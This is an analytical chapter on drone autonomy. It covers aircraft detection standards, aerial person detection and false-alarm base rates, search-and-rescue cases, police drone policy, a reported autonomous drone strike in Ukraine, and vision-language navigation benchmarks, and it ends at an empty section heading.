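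If one aircraft in five near the drone has no transmitter, and the camera misses 5% of those, the drone overlooks 1% of all aircraft. This assumes the receiver never fails and the camera has clear air. In fog or darkness, the camera could miss nearly all the aircraft without transmitters, and the drone would then overlook almost one aircraft in five.

The standard for small drones, ASTM F3442, judges the whole chain from detection to manoeuvre by a risk ratio:

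$$RR = \frac{P(\text{near miss with the system})}{P(\text{near miss without it})}$$

The standard allows a ratio of up to 0.18 for aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 for those that do not. A system can therefore meet the standard if it reduces near misses with aircraft that do not broadcast by only 70%. This is acceptable only if such encounters are rare, so whether the standard is adequate depends on where the drone flies and how much other traffic is there.

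The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, has used the MK30's record to argue against relying on this technology. It told the FAA that two of the drones hitting the same crane within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem", FLYING reports. AOPA was responding to a proposed rule for routine flight beyond visual line of sight, which would rely more on automated detection and less on human observers, Daleo explains in *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas*.

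Hitting a crane is only indirect evidence of how well the MK30 detects aircraft. A crane broadcasts nothing, and software may treat moving aircraft and fixed obstacles separately, so the drone could detect aircraft very well and still hit cranes. The FAA's noise report describes the MK30 as having detect-and-avoid technology and as "independently safe", but it doesn't measure how well the drone detects aircraft. AOPA's argument would be much weaker if Amazon published the distance at which the MK30 detects a light aircraft without a transmitter, and how often it fails to detect one.

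## Identifying people and events on patrol

A patrol drone's software reports people and events to an operator on the ground in four steps. It detects people and objects in single frames, tracks them from one frame to the next, classifies what is happening, and alerts the operator. Errors in one step carry into later steps, so if the detector misses a person, the software cannot track that person or link them to an event such as a broken window.

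Some systems detect people but leave the operator to work out what is happening. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (Sarmah, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the drone sends live video to its remote controller, a phone passes it over a local network to a workstation, and a small detector called YOLOv8-nano marks the people in each frame. The software drops detections that score below a set threshold and draws the rest as boxes over the live video. It does not link one frame to the next or judge what anybody is doing.

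### How many pixels a person covers

For a camera that points straight down, the width of ground that one pixel covers is

$$g = \frac{h\,p}{f}$$

where $h$ is the height of the drone, $p$ the width of a pixel on the sensor and $f$ the focal length of the lens. At 100 metres, with 2.4-micrometre pixels and an 8.8-millimetre lens, $g$ is 2.7 centimetres. A person half a metre wide then spans 18 pixels, which is enough for a good detector.

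Many detectors accept only small images. Sarmah and colleagues, for example, shrink every frame to 640 pixels wide. If the original is 5,472 pixels wide, each pixel in the smaller image covers 23 centimetres of ground, and a person spans about two pixels.

Venkat and Anjali measured how much shrinking video frames worsens detection, using their own 3,840-pixel-wide video of a person walking along a trail. They ran the standard detector YOLO11n on frames shrunk to 640 pixels wide, shrunk to 1,280, and cut into 24 tiles at full resolution. The table gives the share of samples in which the walker was among the detector's 16 highest-scoring marks.

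| Height | Samples | Shrunk to 640 | Shrunk to 1,280 | 24 full-resolution tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117.5 m | 109 | 1.8% | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| 89.2 m | 8 | 37.5% | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| 60.3 m | 26 | 23.1% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| 9.3 m | 52 | 69.2% | 17.3% | 3.8% |

At 117.5 metres, doubling the number of pixels across the frame takes the same detector from nearly useless to nearly always right. Close to the ground, the lower resolution works better, probably because a person who fills a large part of a tile looks nothing like the small figures in the training pictures. Venkat and Anjali suggest that a drone could use its measured height to switch settings as it climbs, but they have not tested this. The high scores also come from an easy target, a walker wearing red on bright gravel.

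Tiling also takes time. One pass of the detector took about 15 milliseconds on a desktop processor, so 24 passes take more than a third of a second, and they would take longer on a small drone's weaker computer.

### Following one person

A typical tracker predicts where each person will be in the next frame, then gives that person's identity to the newly detected box that overlaps the prediction most. With 2.7-centimetre pixels, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 51 pixels a second. At 30 frames a second this is less than two pixels per frame, so the old and new boxes overlap almost entirely. At two frames a second it is 26 pixels, more than the width of the body, so the boxes may not overlap at all and the match depends entirely on the prediction. A drone flying at 10 metres per second also shifts the whole picture by 367 pixels a second, which the software has to estimate and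 subtract.

When two people cross paths, or one of them walks under a tree, the tracker may swap their identities. An operator can then send officers after the wrong person even though the detector marked both people correctly in every frame.

Tracking also removes some false alarms, because the software can ignore a mark that appears in only one frame. It does not remove false alarms from a shrub that looks like a person in every frame.

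### Detectors at places they have not seen

Detectors that do well on ordinary photographs do much worse on pictures taken from the air. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known detector loses 50% of its performance on VisDrone, a large collection of drone pictures from 14 cities, and another loses 30% on a collection of pictures of tiny figures on beaches. Training on aerial pictures helps, but many errors remain. The detector that Sarmah and colleagues trained on VisDrone found 41% of the people in it, and 57.4% of its marks were right, so their description of the system as highly reliable when it flags someone seems too generous. On their own campus, with the drone at 15 to 30 metres, it did well with people in dark clothing on bare concrete but missed some who were further back on grass and others next to banners and tables.

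Figures for familiar places can also mislead. Recall fell from 32.7% to 12.3% in the held-out test described earlier. Venkat and Anjali found a cruder form of this problem in a repackaged copy of HERIDAL, a standard set of mountain-search photographs, where 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. They removed the duplicates, which left 15 locations, and used the remaining images for their most useful experiment.

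Engineers usually set a detector's score threshold by running the detector on sample footage and picking the lowest score that keeps false alarms within a budget. Venkat and Anjali did this at one location, then ran the detector with the same threshold at locations it had never seen. With a budget of 0.5 false alarms per frame, YOLO11n produced 0.87, and with a budget of 1.0 it produced 1.68. An earlier run of the same recipe produced 1.70 and 3.08. Overall, YOLO11n produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as budgeted, and their own small detector produced 3.6 to 4.5 times as many.

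A security firm that tunes its drone at one warehouse and then flies it at another should expect two or three times as many false alarms as it planned for. It could set a new threshold at each site using frames it knows to be empty, an idea that Venkat and Anjali list for future testing.

They also tested a second check by a larger network on the ground. The drone's computer crops the 16 highest-scoring places in each frame and sends them by radio to this network, which has 842,000 parameters and scores them again. At the lower budget, recall rose from 44.9% to 53.7%, a gain of 8.8 points (95% interval 2.4 to 12.5). A control network trained on shuffled labels reached only 6.6% recall, so the gain does not come merely from scoring the crops twice.

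The evidence for the gain has some weaknesses. Recall rose at 10 of the 15 locations, and a single location with 1,312 of the 3,091 people supplied about half of the gain. Venkat and Anjali worked out the paired comparison after seeing the results and have not repeated the run. False detections fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per frame on average, but they fell at only 6 locations, and the change could be chance. Sending only 16 crops also leaves out some people, because the crops included the person in 71% of cases, compared with 81% for all of YOLO11n's marks.

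At two frames a second, 0.64 false detections per frame comes to about 77 a minute, more than anyone could check individually. Most are probably repeated detections of the same few objects, and a tracker would merge many of them.

For a search team, the most important result is that the detectors Venkat and Anjali tested nearly always missed a motionless person in ordinary clothes. An injured walker in a brown coat is a normal case in a search. They filmed the person lying in the open at 117 metres, sitting by a tree at 90 metres and half hidden under branches at 60 metres. The best version of YOLO11n had the person among its top 16 marks in 0 to 7.5% of samples, and their own detector did so in 0 to 1%. When the same person wore a bright vest, they were among the top 16 marks in up to 100% of samples at 90 metres and 95% at 60 metres. The groups were small, some with only five samples, and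 height, pose and cover changed together, so their effects cannot be separated.

### Two real searches

*Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) gives more detail on the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who disappeared in Japan in April 2023. The trained detector, which did about as well as the best published systems on HERIDAL, drew boxes in 1,377 of the 18,759 frames, and an earlier version with less training drew them in 1,522. People reviewed all of these frames and sent four images to the search teams. A simpler program that looks for unusual colours flagged 5,234 images, but reviewers sent none of them to the search teams.

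The detector partly worked as a way to save labour, since the better-trained version left people with 7% of the frames to check. The danger is that it misses someone in the other 93%, which nobody checks. The failure to find Wu-Murad does not prove that the detector failed, because Wu-Murad may never have been in view. The search-team members it missed are better evidence, because they were certainly in view.

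Manzini and Murphy give a plausible reason. People in the standard training pictures often wear clean, bright clothes and stand in the open, and some hold a drone controller. But missing people are often muddy and tend to seek shelter.

A German manhunt in April 2025 was no more successful. After a man killed a family in the village of Weitefeld and fled, a research team photographed the forest from a crewed motor glider about 300 metres up, at roughly 4 centimetres per pixel. Nathan, Gessner and colleagues (2026), in *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions*, judged automatic recognition unrealistic because the vegetation left only a few pixels of any clue visible. Instead, they asked 160 volunteers to search 10,659 images using a program that highlighted unusual colours. The volunteers reported 405 finds, and police checked 238 on the ground, including an old barrel filled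 with soil.

None of the finds was the suspect. In August his body turned up in a field about 200 metres beyond the end of the flight plan. He had died inside an underground concrete pipe, and heavy rain had later washed his body out, so no camera above the forest could have found him in April.

The researchers used the labelled images to test automatic methods. Venkat and Anjali report that fewer than 3.5% of the colour-anomaly programs' marks were correct, and that a trained detector also failed. Nathan and colleagues point to missing context. A tree stump looks odd on its own, so a program that judges one patch at a time flags every stump, while a volunteer who has seen fifty ignores the next one.

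### Why most alerts can be false

Even a detector that is good at a new place can produce mostly false alerts if real events are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of checks in which something is really happening, $r$ the recall, and $q$ the share of uneventful checks that still trigger an alert. The share of alerts that are true is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

Suppose one in 1,000 checks contains a real event, and the detector has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. On average, the 999 uneventful checks produce about 20 false alerts and the real event produces 0.9 true ones, so about 4% of alerts are true. If the drone makes a check every ten seconds, the operator gets a false alert roughly every eight minutes and a true one about every three hours.

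| Real events per 1,000 checks | Recall | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2% | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 2% | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.09% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 2% | 90 | 18 | 83% |

Perfect recall would barely raise the share of alerts that are true. The false-alarm rate would have to fall more than twentyfold for half of the alerts to be true, but the threshold experiment suggests that it is more likely to rise when the drone moves to a new site.

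The same detector does best in the last row, where one check in ten involves a real event and it is right 83% of the time. A police drone that responds to emergency calls may be in a similar position, because someone has already reported a problem at that address. A drone that circles a quiet industrial estate all night matches the first row. A maker that quotes results from one use in good faith can therefore badly mislead a customer who wants the drone for the other.

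### Reading a whole scene

A detector that only draws boxes around people cannot distinguish fighting from dancing. To identify what people are doing, developers increasingly use multimodal models, which take in pictures and text and can answer questions such as "Is anyone in this video hurt?"

*MM-UAVBENCH* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 such models on 5,702 multiple-choice questions about real drone pictures and video. Random guessing would score 25.4%, and people who answered a tenth of the questions scored 80.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best model according to the paper's text, at 54.6%, but the open model Qwen3-VL-32B is slightly ahead in the paper's results, at 55.4%. Both scores are a little over halfway from guessing to the human score.

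The average hides large differences between tasks.

| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding an event | 96.7% | 73.1% |
| Predicting what happens next | 100% | 72.9% |
| Working out someone's intention | 88.7% | 58.2% |
| Telling which way an object is heading | 81.9% | 52.2% |
| Judging damage to a scene | 87.8% | 48.9% |

On the two counting tasks, humans scored only 42% and 29%, and the best models did slightly better. Much of the remaining difficulty comes from the targets' small size, as it did for the detectors. The people marked by annotators cover 0.2% of a frame on average, and accuracy tended to fall as targets got smaller.

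For patrol work, the kinds of error a model makes matter more than its score. Dai and colleagues found that some models confused attackers with defenders or chose the wrong person to track. An operator relying on such a description would see each person correctly boxed but the wrong one identified as the suspect. Some models also had answering habits that had little to do with the image. One almost never answered that a vehicle was turning left or right. Adding a second camera view often reduced accuracy. On questions with one aerial and one ground view, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 79% with the ground view alone and 56% with both.

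These models are now old. A different test, *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), gives an idea of the progress since. On it, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 59.1 on a low setting, against 37.8 for GPT-5.6-Luna and 31.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.0% on MM-UAVBench, within five points of the best model there. GPT-6.1-Sol scored nearly twice as high as Qwen3-VL-8B on what seems to be a harder test, so 55% is very probably out of date as a measure of the best models. Progress is uneven, though. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 76.7 on questions about three-dimensional layout but 38.6 on those the test groups under reasoning, and judging an event probably depends more on reasoning.

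### Faces, plates and weapons

Identifying a person takes far more image detail than detecting one. With the camera from the earlier example at 100 metres, a face 16 centimetres wide covers about 6 pixels, and the letters on a licence plate, about 7 centimetres tall, cover fewer than 3. A handgun 20 centimetres long covers 7 pixels and a phone 5 or 6. At that size, a network has little information for telling them apart except how the person is holding the object.

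A longer lens makes faces and number plates larger in the image but creates other problems. If a face recogniser needs 50 pixels across the face, the drone needs a 75-millimetre lens. The frame then covers a strip of ground only 17 metres wide, so the operator has to know where to point the camera. If the camera turns by a hundredth of a degree during the exposure, the image blurs by more than 5 pixels. The drone also has to stay well off to one side, because faces and plates can't be seen from directly above. This puts more air between the camera and the target, and Nguyen and colleagues list air turbulence among the main obstacles at long range.

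Since 2021, the US intelligence research agency IARPA has funded BRIAR, a programme that tries to identify people by the whole body as well as the face. Its data include pictures taken from up to 400 metres high and up to a kilometre away. Nathan and colleagues note that such methods fail entirely when vegetation hides most of the person.

Searching a list of suspects adds a base-rate problem of its own. If the chance that two different faces match by mistake is 1 in 100,000, this sounds very safe. But a drone that compares each passer-by with a list of 10,000 people makes 10,000 comparisons, and the chance of at least one false match is

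$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

The software would produce about 48 false matches in a crowd of 500 innocent people. An error rate measured on sharp, frontal photographs would also be too low for small, slightly blurred faces seen at an angle.

### When an operator accepts the error

A wrong match causes harm only when someone acts on it. Two well-known American cases, both involving cameras on the ground, show different ways this can happen.

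In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered a woman and four girls out of their car at gunpoint after a plate reader reported the car as stolen. The stolen vehicle was a Montana motorcycle with the same plate number. The camera had read the number correctly, so better image recognition would not have prevented the stop, but checking the vehicle type would have.

Earlier that year Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. A face search on a poor still from a shop's security camera had returned his old driving-licence photograph as a possible match. A security contractor then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. This looked like independent confirmation, but the contractor had only watched the video and had not seen the theft in person. An investigation should have caught the software's error.

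How much an operator helps depends on how often they reject false alerts. If the operator on the patrol with one real event per 1,000 checks accepts 95% of the true alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones, about 0.86 true alerts and 2 false ones get through. As a result, 30% of the responses go to a real event instead of 4%. This improvement assumes an alert operator with a clear picture. After a few hours of nothing but false alarms, an operator may start to dismiss everything. An operator who has come to trust the software may accept everything, and then the review no longer helps. Both problems get worse when one person watches several drones.

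A reviewer also needs information that the software did not use. If the operator sees only the 7 pixels that the weapon detector used, marked with a red box and the word "gun", his agreement is very weak evidence that the detector is right. Zooming in, waiting for the person to turn, or ringing the caller back would each provide new information.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya attack drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage told the *New York Times* that the drone had flown without a pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided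 Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three Ukrainians flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small, unencrypted Nvidia computers inside, so they could examine the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code for the kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a missing antenna alone would not prove autonomy, because an old-fashioned autopilot can also fly to fixed coordinates in radio silence. A drone with that kind of autopilot would not need the Nvidia computer.

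By this account, people chose the petrol station and software chose the exact point to hit. According to DroneXL, the most likely target was propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering.

The deaths are therefore weak evidence of misidentification. The immediate failure was in navigation or obstacle avoidance, and a drone that had recognised the tanks perfectly would have hit the same wall. The deaths do show the danger of having nobody who can reject an error, because without a radio link no operator could have called off the attack when the drone came in too low or when people appeared below.

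Headlines overstate how much is known about how the software picked its target. The code lists the objects the drone could attack but does not record what it detected in its last seconds. Investigators inferred from its training and destination that it was targeting propane tanks, but it may have selected something else or not yet selected a target. Local air defence officials do not know why Russia chose petrol pumps, propane tanks and recruitment offices for these tests. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the weapon as a preprogrammed tool that had learned in simulation to hunt specific objects, which would limit its choice of targets. The accounts also come from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the *Times* article.

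### Police claims and objections

Police forces and drone makers claim that these drones save officers' time, make encounters safer and calmer, and help to solve crimes. A drone could make an encounter safer by correcting a caller's mistake. If a caller reports a man with a gun and clear video shows an umbrella, officers can know this before they arrive. This only works if the video is good enough to tell an umbrella from a gun.

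Maftah (2026), in *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations*, examined such claims for the police oversight board in Berkeley, California, and recommended that the city reject its police department's proposal. Part of the case rests on San Francisco's clearance rates, the share of crimes that police count as solved. After the drones arrived, the yearly gain in clearance rates was 0.6 percentage points larger than before for robbery, assault and burglary, the categories where police flew drones most, and 5.9 points larger for a comparison group of rape, arson and larceny. Maftah concludes that the drone categories did worse.

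That result depends entirely on arson, whose clearance rate jumped from 9.2% to 27.1%. Without arson, the comparison group's yearly gain is 0.9 points smaller, and the drone categories come out slightly ahead. Maftah calls the arson figure volatile and the whole comparison descriptive. With three categories on each side, the comparison cannot show whether drones help. Arguably, the forces that want to buy drones bear the burden of proof, and in that narrower sense the objection stands.

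Civil-liberties objections to police drones apply whether or not the drones help solve crimes. Maftah reports that 78% of San Francisco's drone flights were for property crimes, although police usually present the drones as a tool for emergencies. Maftah also reports that police flew them over the Pride celebrations and a skateboarding event. In 2017 sheriffs' drones filmed peaceful protests in Berkeley and Richmond. US courts have held that police need a warrant to scan a home with a thermal camera, but a drone with such a camera can scan homes as it flies past.

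San Francisco's drone flights were concentrated in the Tenderloin, Mission, SoMa and Bayview, which Maftah describes as the districts with the highest shares of minority and low-income residents. If every flight produces some false alerts, people in these districts will be wrongly suspected more often, even if the detector is equally accurate for everyone.

Berkeley's proposed policy lists 13 permitted emergency uses, requires the police to delete footage that is not evidence within 60 days, and makes them publish each flight within 14 days. It sets no measures of success, and Maftah wants the council to set some by law before any trial begins, covering response time, compliance with warrants, the spread of flights across the city, and cost. A count of how often the drone directed officers to the wrong person would be a sensible addition. The police could collect it easily, because an officer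 on the scene usually finds out within minutes whether the alert was right.

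## Flying from spoken or written instructions

In vision-language navigation, a model uses camera images and an instruction in ordinary language to choose where a drone flies. A misunderstanding therefore directly affects the aircraft's movement, whereas a person can ignore a mistaken report from a patrol drone's detector. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs*, a survey by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), gives the example "fly past the collapsed bridge and find people waving from the rooftops". The operator does not have to know where the bridge is or draw a route. Spoken commands also depend on speech recognition, which can confuse "gate five" with "gate nine" over a noisy radio.

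### From words to motion

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldVLN*, write the task as one choice repeated many times. At step $t$ the software has the instruction $\ell$, the camera pictures so far $o_{\le t}$ and its own earlier moves $a_{<t}$, and it picks the next move:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_{\le t},\, a_{<t},\, \ell), \qquad a_t = (\Delta x, \Delta y, \Delta z, \Delta\psi)$$

The move shifts the drone some metres forward, sideways and up or down, and turns it through the angle $\Delta\psi$. A conventional controller flies the drone there, the camera takes new pictures, and the loop starts again. The loop ends when the model outputs a stop command or reaches a limit on the number of steps. Because the controller runs the motors, the drone usually stays stable even when the model chooses a bad move.

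Designs differ in how they turn an instruction into movement. A large language model can write a plan and call tools to carry it out, as the *PEACE* planner in the first chapter does. A tool is a ready-made function, such as flying to a waypoint, reading the battery level or landing. An operator can read the plan before take-off. But the model's only information about the scene comes from its tools, so if a detector labels the wrong building as the warehouse, the drone carries out the plan correctly but at the wrong building.

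End-to-end models skip the written plan and use a single network that takes in images and the instruction and outputs the next moves. *AirNav* (Cai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes one, AirVLN-R1, which outputs up to eight moves at a time, chosen from four types: forward, turn left, turn right and stop. End-to-end models need no hand-made list of objects, but they give the operator no plan to check. They can also learn shortcuts. If most training flights with a tower in view circled the tower, the network may circle the next tower whatever the instruction.

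*KinoUAV* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks. A language model that also takes images as input chooses the next waypoint, and a much smaller network chooses the acceleration needed to reach it. The smaller network also estimates how much free space lies ahead of and below the drone.

WorldVLN predicts the coming scene before it chooses a move:

1. It compresses the pictures so far into a list of numbers that describes the scene.
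2. It predicts how this description will change over the next few moments if the drone follows the instruction.
3. A second network works out which movement would cause that change, and the drone makes it.
4. The software throws the prediction away and replaces it with a description of the new pictures.

The last step stops prediction errors from accumulating. The system makes predictions because a network trained on video has learned how a view changes as the camera moves, whereas one trained on captioned photographs has mostly learned the names of things. Zhao and colleagues trained their network on recorded flights, then rewarded it for simulated flights that stayed near an expert's path and ended near the target.

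### The strongest recent result

In November 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues reported in *Fly as Instructed* that their system reached 83.7% of its goals in 521 simulated flights, against 45.3% for WorldVLN. Their design also starts from a video model, but it turns the features that the model computes from the last four pictures directly into four small moves, without generating a future scene in flight. Two added modules account for most of the gain.

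One module tracks progress. For each word $i$ of the instruction that describes a task, it estimates the probability $m_i$ that the drone has already carried it out. The network gives every word a score that sets how much the word influences the next move, and the module adds this term to the score:

$$\beta \log(1 - m_i + \varepsilon)$$

$\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. With $\beta = 1$, a word that is 90% likely to be finished keeps about a tenth of its influence relative to words the drone has yet to act on. Once every clause has looked complete for several decisions in a row, the software issues the stop command.

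On 170 flights with multi-step instructions, the system without the module did the steps in the right order 24.1% of the time and never stopped by itself. With the module, it got the order right on 81.2% of flights and stopped correctly on 77.1%. A version that fed the network one clause at a time got the order right on 70.0%, and a version that moved between clauses on a timer did so on 52.4%.

The other module handles obstacles. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt scenes in 3D and let the simulated drone try detours to the left and right. The network learned from the detours that reached the goal without contact, with an extra penalty for passing too close to surfaces. On 170 flights designed to test obstacle avoidance, the collision rate fell from 64.1% to 17.1%. During these tests the network had its camera and flight data but not the obstacle map from training.

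The table gives the main measures for all 521 flights.

| Measure | A flight counts if the drone | Full system | Without the two modules | WorldVLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | gets to the goal, whether or not it stops there | 83.7% | 54.5% | 45.3% |
| Order of steps | completes the required steps in order | 79.8% | 43.6% | 34.7% |
| Correct stopping | completes the steps in order and stops by itself | 77.0% | 0% | 31.5% |
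| Collision-free | touches nothing, wherever it ends up | 86.8% | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Safe arrival | reaches the goal and touches nothing | 76.6% | 40.3% | 30.3% |

Zhou and colleagues recorded 69 flights, about one in eight, as not collision-free. They count uncertain contacts against the system, so a few of those flights may have touched nothing. A third of the test flights were obstacle tests, and a drone crossing open ground should do better. Even so, 37 of the 436 flights that reached the goal failed the stricter test of safe arrival.

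The lead over WorldVLN is far too large to be due to chance, but it depends partly on the choice of tests. The share of goals reached rose from 43% to 84% on the 340 flights that tested obstacles or progress, which the two modules were built for, but only from 77% to 84% on the 181 general flights. Zhou and colleagues also ran the rival systems on their own suite. OpenVLA-UAV, an end-to-end model, reached 27.4% of goals there, while a system of the same name averages 65.6% on the test set that Zhao and colleagues used, so drone buyers can't compare scores from different suites.

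Wording is a bigger weakness than the drone's 80.6% success rate on single instructions suggests. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 500 pairs of instructions that meant the same thing in different words, and it flew both instructions correctly in 38.2% of pairs. If it had succeeded 80.6% of the time on each half of the pairs, it would have flown both correctly in at least 61.2% of them, because at most 38.8% could have included a failure. So the reworded instructions must have been harder than the single ones. An operator who has learned one phrasing that works can't assume that a colleague's phrasing will work too.

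The drone correctly followed both of two instructions with different meanings, given from the same starting point, in 56.4% of pairs, compared with 20.8% for the best competing method. A network that ignores the words and does whatever the scene usually calls for would fail this test.

Cai and colleagues found that navigation performance also depends on who gives the instructions. They had GPT-4o write instructions in the style of ten types of user. AirVLN-R1 did best with instructions in the style of teachers and experienced users of navigation apps. It did worse with those in the style of retired people, which were long and repetitive, and of primary school pupils, which left out spatial detail. Real operators probably vary more than this, because one model imitated all ten groups.

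### Arriving is not enough

A short command can leave out most of the steps in a task. *HUGE-Bench* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "inspect the building on the left", which requires the drone to find the building, fly to it, descend, circle it at a safe distance and return to its starting position. The drone's final position alone can't show whether it carried out the inspection, because a drone that flew to the building and straight back would end in the same place.

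Guo and colleagues therefore score the path as well as its end. If the correct path consists of $N$ points, and $d_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to the nearest part of the drone's actual path, the coverage is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[d_i < \delta]$$

with $\delta$ set to 1, 2 or 5 metres. Coverage ignores order, so a drone that flew the route backwards would get full marks, and the benchmark adds a separate measure that penalises this.

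Guo and colleagues tested six models on simulated copies of four real places. The best, $\pi_{0.5}$, covered 58% of the correct path on average and completed 62% of the stages from short commands. When it was trained and tested with step-by-step instructions, these figures rose to 70% and 78%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from working out the missing steps. Short commands are more realistic for police or security work, since an operator with time to dictate every step could probably draw the route.

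The benchmark also shows that a low collision rate can be misleading. OpenVLA had the lowest rate, 0.3%, but covered only 11% of the path. Guo and colleagues warn that scores like this may come from a drone spinning in place. Because a drone can avoid collisions without making progress, safe arrival is the most useful single measure in the previous table.

A model that succeeds more often can also collide more often. On the KinoUAV benchmark, the end-to-end model AerialVLA succeeded on 52.3% of flights and collided on 28.3%, while the older TravelUAV succeeded on 20.1% and collided on 16.9%. Yang and colleagues report 89.3% success and 6.0% collisions for their own system on maps from its training. On a map it had never seen, success fell to 64.6% and collisions rose to 8.9%. The system evidently generalised better to new objects than to new layouts, since success only fell to 87.1% with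 an unfamiliar target object on a familiar map.

The KinoUAV task is also easier than it sounds. The drone receives the target's rough direction and distance, such as "front-left 50m", until it is within 5 metres of a point 12 metres above the target. It has to find the object from a description only after that, when the target is almost underneath it. The drone also starts facing the right way. When it started facing a random direction, success fell to 82.1% and collisions almost doubled, to 11.6%. The average speed was 1.7 metres per second, and a patrol drone at 10 metres per second would have far less time to correct a mistake.

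In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the free-space estimate helped the system avoid crashing. Without it, the system kept accelerating downwards until it hit the ground. A version that kept the estimate but had no training on true distances flew forward without climbing enough and hit a roof. On the same flight, the full system moved sideways, climbed and reached the target.

The clearest evidence that runs counted as successful can include collisions comes from ground robots. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six published navigation systems in simulated houses, using a benchmark they built called VLN-SAFE. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful runs included at least one collision. OmniNav, the system with the highest success rate, also had the largest share of successful runs with a collision.

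In the usual simulator setup, a robot that drives into a wall slides along it and carries on, which masks the effect of collisions on success rates. When Pham and colleagues made the wall stop the robot, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, with the largest drop for OmniNav, from 67.5% to 31.4%. Only three of the papers they surveyed stated which setting they had used.

These percentages don't apply to drones, which fly mostly in open air and move in three dimensions. A "collision" here means only that the simulator's map cut a move short, with no force or damage. The same contact is likely to be worse for a drone, because its spinning propellers can't slide along a wall as a wheeled robot can. A drone simulator that let the aircraft graze a wall and continue would overstate success in the same way.

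Pham and colleagues also tested whether a navigation model's own scores predicted collisions. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the models' scores achieved 0.30 to 0.67, depending on the model and the kind of score. Simple geometry from a depth camera achieved 0.76 to 0.83. If this also holds in the air, a drone needs a separate distance sensor to judge whether its next move is safe, however confident the model is.

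### What has flown outside a simulator

Almost all the figures so far come from simulation. Zhou and colleagues also flew a real drone on six tasks, indoors and outdoors, including landing on a blue box, circling a tree and flying round a seated person. They report one recorded flight for each task, which shows that the system can run on a real drone, but six flights are too few to show how often it works.

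Cai and colleagues ran a much more informative test, with 100 indoor and 100 outdoor tasks. AirVLN-R1 completed 53 of the 200, or 26.5%. It had scored 51.8% in simulated city scenes that were built from real aerial surveys and were new to it. It had no further training for the real flights, and adapting it to the aircraft and its camera might have narrowed the gap. The real tasks also differed from the simulated ones, so the drop does not reflect only the move from simulation to real flight. Both figures count a flight as successful if it ends within a set distance of the target, with 20 metres given as an example. A circle of that radius covers about 1,260 square metres, enough to hold several houses. The main results do not include a collision rate.

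### How one flight goes wrong

Suppose an operator says, "Fly along the canal, turn left after the second warehouse, and hover over the loading bay behind it." Trees hide the first warehouse, so the drone doesn't detect it, counts the second as the first, and turns left after the third, 90 metres too late.

Once a drone enters the wrong street, every new picture comes from there, so each move builds on the mistake. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave early moves more weight in training.

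A progress module like the one in *Fly as Instructed* might make things worse. Once the drone has passed a warehouse and turned left, the module could mark that clause as finished and reduce the influence of its words, which the network would need to detect the error. The satellite receiver does not help either, because the instruction contains no coordinates to compare with the correct position it gives.

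If there is no loading bay behind the third warehouse, the drone cannot complete the last part of the instruction and searches until it reaches its step limit or runs low on battery. If there is one, the drone hovers over it and reports that it has arrived. This second outcome is more dangerous because the operator sees the expected loading bay on the screen.

The flight is invented, but each part of it resembles something seen in tests. Guo and colleagues found that the model $\pi_0$ sometimes flew a neat circle around the wrong object. On long inspection and mapping tasks, it lost track of its progress and stopped early or repeated itself. Drones also often stop too late. In AirNav's unseen scenes, 62.7% of AirVLN-R1's flights came close enough to the target at some point, but only 51.8% ended there, so about one in six of the flights that got close enough flew on.

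As a simple safeguard, the drone could mark its chosen building on the operator's map before it turns. The operator could then quickly correct a miscount, provided they know which warehouse they meant.

### Language-model agents under stress

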